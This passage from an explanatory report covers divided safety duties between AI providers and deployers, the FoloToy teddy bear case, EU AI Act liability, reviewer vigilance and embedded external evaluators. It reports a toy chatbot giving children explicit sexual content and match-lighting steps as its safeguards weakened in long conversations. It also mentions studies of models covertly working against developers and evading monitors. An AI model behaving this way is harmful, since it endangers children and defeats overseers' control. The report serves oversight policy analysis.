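| Deployer | Choice of model, instructions to the model, extra filters, age settings, length of conversations | How the provider trained the model, and sometimes when it changes the model |
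| User | Any settings the deployer offers | Nearly all of the other safeguards |

Problems caused by system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a model, are especially hard to trace. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company in the chain can add its own, often without the others' knowledge. If the model treats some groups unfairly, a company can't tell whether the cause is its own instructions, another company's, or the combination.

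### Responsibilities borrowed from cloud computing

Cloud companies have long divided security work with their customers. The company protects its buildings and machines, for example, while the customer decides which employees can open which files. Microsoft now applies this approach, called shared responsibility, to AI, which it separates into the platform that runs a model, the application that uses the platform, and people's use of the application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security.

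The division of responsibility depends on what the customer buys. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft is responsible for running the whole application, including its safety systems. The customer manages how its staff use the product and what data they give it. A customer that builds its own application on Azure must secure that application, although Microsoft supplies safety filters and shares responsibility for tuning and integrating the model. A customer that brings its own model must secure that too, and Microsoft provides only the infrastructure. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition, has published a similar framework with five layers.

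Providers' usage policies, by contrast, specify what customers must prevent but leave them to work out how. OpenAI's policies, for example, require companies that deploy its models to "keep minors safe" and forbid them to expose children to sexual or violent content. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, tells deployers they must obey such terms, make sure their own customers do too, and add their own filtering and monitoring.

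Both kinds of document make the deployer responsible for its product, but a deployer could agree to both without finding out how the product behaves in an hour-long conversation.

The cloud model also works better for data security than for conversation. If someone steals a customer's files, investigators can often trace the theft to a stolen password or a flaw in the host's software. A harmful answer may depend on the AI model's training, two sets of instructions, a filter and the earlier conversation, so each company can show that its own part worked as designed.

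### How the gap opens

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that each company in an algorithmic supply chain has an "accountability horizon", beyond which it can't see what the others are doing. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, and some left the work to whoever came before or after them in the chain.

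*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) connects this attitude to modular design, in which companies take responsibility only for the components they directly control. It also cautions that researchers have documented relatively few of the relationships between companies. The interviews therefore show that some engineers think this way, but not how often this leads to a dangerous product.

Every company may do its own job diligently while nobody is responsible for testing the combined safeguards. This differs from social shirking, where people with the same job relax because others are doing it too.

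Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to 0.1% of forbidden questions early in a conversation, and to 2% after half an hour. The provider tests short conversations and measures 0.1%. The toymaker trusts that figure and tests only the microphone and speaker. If a child asks 20 forbidden questions late in a conversation, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

compared with about 2% at the rate the provider measured. Neither company has made an error in its own tests, but the toymaker has false confidence in its product.

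A deployer that does test the combination can't rely on the result indefinitely. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that a sound audit can become inaccurate when the provider changes the model, so the deployer has to keep the audit up to date even though it neither makes the changes nor sees when they happen. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in AI hiring systems, where the company that is legally responsible may not have technical control.

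### FoloToy's teddy bear

One of the best-documented failures at the boundary between providers and deployers involved Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the bear for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model on a website.

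Makers of earlier talking toys could review everything the toys might say. Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, chose its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. A toymaker that uses a chatbot can't review every possible reply in advance, so it depends on safeguards that it may not have built.

OpenAI told PIRG that it didn't permit anyone under 13 to use any of its models, that it gave companies tools to detect harmful content, and that it monitored its services for policy violations. PIRG could not establish whether toymakers had to use those tools or were using them. FoloToy had promised much less. Unlike some competitors, it did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails, and it gave no age range for the bear.

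PIRG bought four toys and got three to work well enough to test. In short conversations, a toy bear called Kumma tended to give some information about drugs or sex and then change the subject. It also told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When using a Mistral model, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. When using GPT-4o in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the researchers had not mentioned.

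The researchers had raised the subject of sex and sometimes kept pressing it. They thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, and the toys' answers varied between attempts. The tests therefore show that the safeguards could fail badly, but not how many children heard such answers.

OpenAI had warned in August 2025 that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions", but the other two toys did better. The small robot Miko 3 usually treated each question as the start of a new conversation, which gave its safeguards little time to weaken. Curio's rocket, called Grok, kept to firmer limits in long conversations, although its small print listed OpenAI among the companies that might receive a child's data. PIRG could not tell which models these two toys used, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the toymaker's safeguards. Still, a toymaker could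 reduce the danger through its own design.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for policy violations within days of the report, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, then resumed sales about a week later. The company said in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* that it had spent "a full week" reviewing, testing and reinforcing its safety modules.

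Accounts differ on which model the bear used when it returned. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 on the website where owners choose a model, and concluded that the suspension appeared to be over. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. If FoloToy did switch, OpenAI's strongest penalty only led it to change suppliers. Either way, a parent would have had trouble finding out whose safeguards were protecting the child.

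The repair seems to have worked. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes when PIRG tested it again in December 2025. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the toy cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

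Another toymaker, Alilo, promised a rigorous review after PIRG's tests in 2025, but a year later its plastic bunny, sold for children as young as three, was still giving sexually explicit answers. GoLabs' stuffed panda also failed the 2026 tests, and both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

Retailers are also part of this chain. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 organizations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Amazon then removed toys from several brands, including Alilo, GoLabs, Miko and Curio. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, although campaigners said a few toys had slipped through and the approval process was unclear.

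The Kumma case supports only part of the critics' claim about responsibility. OpenAI's policy made FoloToy responsible for protecting children, and both companies acted quickly once PIRG published its results. The failure came earlier, when FoloToy put a bear with weak safeguards on sale and an outside group had to discover the problem. The case also doesn't prove that FoloToy relied on OpenAI's safeguards. The company may have given safety little thought, and might have sold the same bear with a model that had no safeguards.

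### Liability for a chatbot's conduct

No court appears to have considered either company's responsibility for Kumma. The closest ruling from this period concerns Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character Technologies, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed.

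Judge Conway allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling determined only who might be liable. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could determine liability.

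The ruling shows that a company that supplies part of a chatbot can't count on leaving all the liability to the company whose name is on the product. But if helping with integration exposes a provider to lawsuits, its lawyers may advise it to sell access to the model and stay out of the customer's testing. That would widen the gap unless a provider could also be liable for defects in the model itself.

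Courts have not yet settled how far these principles extend to AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of how laws written for people apply when a company's models or agents break them.

### How the EU divides the duties

The EU AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from most of the industry. Under the Act, a company that sells an AI system under its own name is the system's provider, even if another company trained the model. A deployer is an organization that uses the system in its work. FoloToy would be the provider of the bear's AI system, OpenAI would be the provider of a general-purpose model, and a nursery that bought the bear would be a deployer. A family that used it at home would have no deployer duties.

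Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they sell there, so a toymaker selling in the EU could not avoid the Act by being based in Singapore.

The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must manage the system's risks, test it, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious problems. The provider of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it enough to understand what it can and can't do. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test for that risk and reduce it.

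A company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same happens if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes the system high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, which it can do in its terms.

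In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act and postponed several deadlines. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists the current dates.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Most other rules | August 2, 2026 |
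| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2028 |

For high-risk systems, these rules address much of the gap by making one company responsible for testing the finished system. That company can't defend itself by pointing out that the model passed its developer's tests.

The Act's testing requirements for high-risk AI might not cover Kumma, a talking bear. AI in a toy is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Toymakers can often certify their own toys. In that case, the Act's general bans and its duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI would still apply. Even if Kumma did count as high-risk, the testing requirements would not apply until August 2028. Technical standards are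 late too. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that companies need for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The Act also doesn't fully solve the problem of a model that changes after testing. A toymaker may have a duty to keep its product safe but be unable to see that the provider has updated the model. A contract could require the provider to give notice, but a small toymaker has little power to demand that term from OpenAI or Google.

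Liability law may reach cases that the AI Act misses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. This gives both a toymaker and a model provider a reason to care about the finished toy. But the directive recognizes only certain kinds of damage, such as physical injury or medically recognized psychological injury, so a child who hears an explicit answer but suffers no such damage has no claim.

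### Why divided duties can make sense

A defender of the present arrangement can reply that companies divide duties because they control different things. OpenAI can train its model to refuse requests, which a toymaker can't do. FoloToy knows it is selling a teddy bear and can limit conversations to five minutes. Making one company responsible for everything would put it in charge of risks it can't see or prevent.

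Cost is another reason. Suppose a thorough test of a finished product costs $20,000. A provider with 10,000 business customers would spend $200 million testing their products and would need expertise in everything from toys to tax advice, while each deployer has to test only its own product. The toy tests fit this argument, since Miko and Curio kept their toys under better control and FoloToy fixed its bear in about a week once it had a reason to.

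*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) offers a more careful version of the reply. It would keep the organization that uses an AI system primarily responsible, but assign duties to the other companies according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. It also identifies an obstacle. Companies often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and a deployer can't manage a danger that only the provider knows about.

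Dividing liability can also leave a worthwhile test undone. Suppose a $60,000 test of the finished product would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. If a court would split the damages equally between the provider and the deployer, the test would save each only $50,000, so neither would pay for it alone. A company that expected to bear the whole loss would pay. The two companies could share the cost at $30,000 each, but only if both knew about the danger and discussed it before the product went on sale.

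Providers have not always used the simple controls they have. PIRG signed up as a developer with five of them and described the results in a report that Futurism's *Model Behavior* covered. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, but asked no substantive questions about the product. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG meant to use its models. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than two dozen toys whose sellers advertised them as running on leading AI models. The providers' age limits applied to people who used the chatbots, but often not to companies that built products for children. Asking about the intended customers would not prove that a toy was safe, and a dishonest company could lie, but it would at least tell the provider that its model was going into a children's toy.

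## Measures meant to preserve scrutiny and restraint

A provider can easily ask new customers what they plan to build, but this won't help a reviewer who has stopped reading permission prompts or restrain a company that releases more because its safeguards look strong. Those problems need other remedies, and researchers have tested the ones for inattention far better than the ones for excessive risk-taking.

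### Planted threats

Airport screeners spend their shifts looking for bombs that almost never appear. To keep them alert, many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn straight away whether they caught or missed the fake threat.

People are more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

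Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Only a short burst of practice with frequent targets and feedback on every answer worked. People then stayed alert through a period of rare targets without feedback. The practice made them more willing to report a target but no better at recognizing one, so it probably also causes more false alarms.

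Planted failures can also stop people from trusting a machine too much. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed wrong advice.

A company could do the same for people who supervise coding agents. Suppose a reviewer sees 500 requests a week and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The reviewer then sees about one dangerous request every two weeks, and the company may never hear about the ones the reviewer misses. If the company plants ten harmless imitations a week, it has 100 results after ten weeks. A reviewer who caught 80 of the 100 imitations probably has a true catch rate between 72% and 88%.

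Anthropic's experiment with planted commands measured reviewers' vigilance, but couldn't show whether regular tests would improve it. The planted commands would also have to look like real requests, or reviewers would learn to recognize the tests instead of the dangers.

An AI monitor doesn't get bored, so planted attacks are useful mainly for measuring its performance. The company learns most by running the same attack past each layer separately, because the results show which layers fail together. It can then mix attacks that the classifier missed into the human reviewers' work, since people relax when a good classifier leaves them almost nothing to find.

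### Making people answer for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was usually right. Some students expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards. Others expected to answer for something else, such as their speed, or for nothing at all. The first group overlooked fewer problems that the aid had missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

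The result may not fully apply to professionals. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, holding pilots accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people.

Accountability can also reduce social loafing. In *Identifiability as a deterrent to social loafing* (1981), Williams, Harkins and Latané found that people cheered less loudly in groups than alone, but not when they believed the experimenters could measure each person's noise. Similarly, naming a safety lead made some teams of AI agents safer.

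For people who review AI actions, this suggests recording who approved each flagged action, having someone recheck a random sample, and asking reviewers to explain any mistakes. Judging reviewers by how many cases they clear per hour would undermine this, because it would also make them accountable for speed.

### Making developers bear more of the loss

Insurers limit moral hazard by leaving customers with part of each loss. The best test of cost-sharing is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to plans that paid different shares of their medical bills. *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (Manning et al., 1987) found that medical spending was 45% higher for people with free care than for people who paid 95% of their bills up to a yearly limit. RAND's researchers also found that families who had to pay cut back on effective care as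 well as unnecessary care. The experiment measured how much care people used, not how well they avoided accidents, so it supports the principle but doesn't predict how an AI company would respond.

Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $50 million and cause $100 million of expected damage to other people. If the company had to pay for 20% of the damage, it would still gain $30 million. It would break even at 50%, and above that it would do better to hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards.

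Liability uses the courts to make a company pay for more of the harm it causes. It works best when victims can trace the damage to the company and the company can afford to pay. Lawmakers could require insurance for losses larger than the company's total worth, and insurers could charge more for weak safeguards. But insurers would have few past accidents to base their prices on, and a court case comes too late to stop a catastrophe.

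If an outside evaluator finds that a safeguard is weak, customers, regulators or the company's board may object before anyone is hurt. This works only if the evaluator can detect the weakness and someone who hears about it has the power to act.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to work mostly with finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, but the point is sound, since testing a finished model cannot prevent an accident during its training.

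On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can, however, require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

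Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

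In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors with narrower tasks. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
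| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its monitors missed | The first phase focuses on that one run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

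OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

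Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

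The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because those are the models that worry many of the companies' own staff. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may matter more than publication, since the committee can halt a release.

None of these arrangements has yet been shown to change a release decision. OpenAI's pilots have barely begun, and Transluce is not due to start until early December. OpenAI says earlier outside tests shaped its deployment decisions, but outsiders can't check this without knowing what it had planned before the tests. Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models 25 days after METR's report, but the timing alone doesn't show that the report led to the pause.

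An earlier review did change a company's document. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the text. But METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, and the review could not have stopped the model's release because it was already on the market.

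According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law adopted in July 2026 made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A company can't cancel these audits as it could a pilot program. But developers change models and safeguards many times a year, so an annual audit may often examine decisions that the company has already carried out.

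### Fixed caps and conditional limits

Evaluators can tell a developer that its safeguards are weaker than it thinks, but they don't stop it from building something more dangerous when the safeguards are strong. A limit on capability addresses this directly, but only if it stays fixed.

A fixed cap limits how capable AI systems may be, however good the safeguards become. The developer can't respond to a new safeguard by building a more capable system, so in the single-developer model all further safety work goes towards lowering the risk. A conditional limit rises when the developer shows that its safeguards are adequate, so it allows compensation by design.

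Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its developer adds a safeguard and believes it will cut the risk tenfold, but it only halves the risk.

| Rule | Risk the developer expects | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Capability may rise until the underlying danger doubles | 0.2% | 1% |
| Capability may rise until the estimated risk is 1% again | 1% | 5% |

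The last rule turns Wilde's risk homeostasis into policy. Even if everyone judges the safeguard correctly, the risk returns to 1% each time. Society might accept that in return for a more useful model, but the rule also makes any mistake about the safeguards much more harmful. The middle rule reduces the harm from such mistakes by letting the developer use up only part of the apparent gain.

### The Altman and Brockman proposal

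On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

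The proposal is therefore a conditional limit. It could slow a developer whose safeguards lag behind, and because it would apply to every company, it would weaken the excuse that a less careful rival will go ahead anyway. How much risk compensation it would allow depends on details that Altman and Brockman left open, including where to set the first limit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Such a rule could have affected GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released although its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

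Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 2.08 in this example. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would set a minimum score.

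Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes these drawbacks.

Loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

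Loss is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan argued that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on loss could lead to a form of risk compensation. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into making the same progress through reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

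In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the leading downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, even a permanent cap on perplexity would only halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers neatly, and the slowdown might be smaller because companies under a cap would have more reason to find other ways to improve their models.

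Kaplan suggested also tracking a model's capability once all its training is done, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. This would close some of the loopholes, though several of these are harder to measure than loss.

### The price of a fixed cap

Even a well-measured cap on capability would not limit how many people use a model or what they let it do. A company could connect the same model to more bank accounts and power stations, so regulators might have to cap access too.

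A cap also means giving up benefits. Altman and Brockman cite scientific discoveries, new treatments and defense against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building smarter AI. A fixed cap would forbid a stronger model even if safeguards became good enough to make it safe. Developers would also lose one of the incentives that led Anthropic to build better classifiers, since improving safeguards would no longer get them permission to release a model.

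If a cap binds only careful companies, others will take the lead. OpenAI says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Governments could make a cap apply to everyone, but they would have to verify compliance, including in countries that would gain from ignoring it.

A temporary cap would avoid some of these drawbacks. For example, governments could keep the cap fixed for two years, regardless of what safeguards companies announced, then review it using results from outside tests. Developers could still hope to earn a higher cap, but they couldn't take more risk because of a new safeguard before anyone had found out how well it worked.
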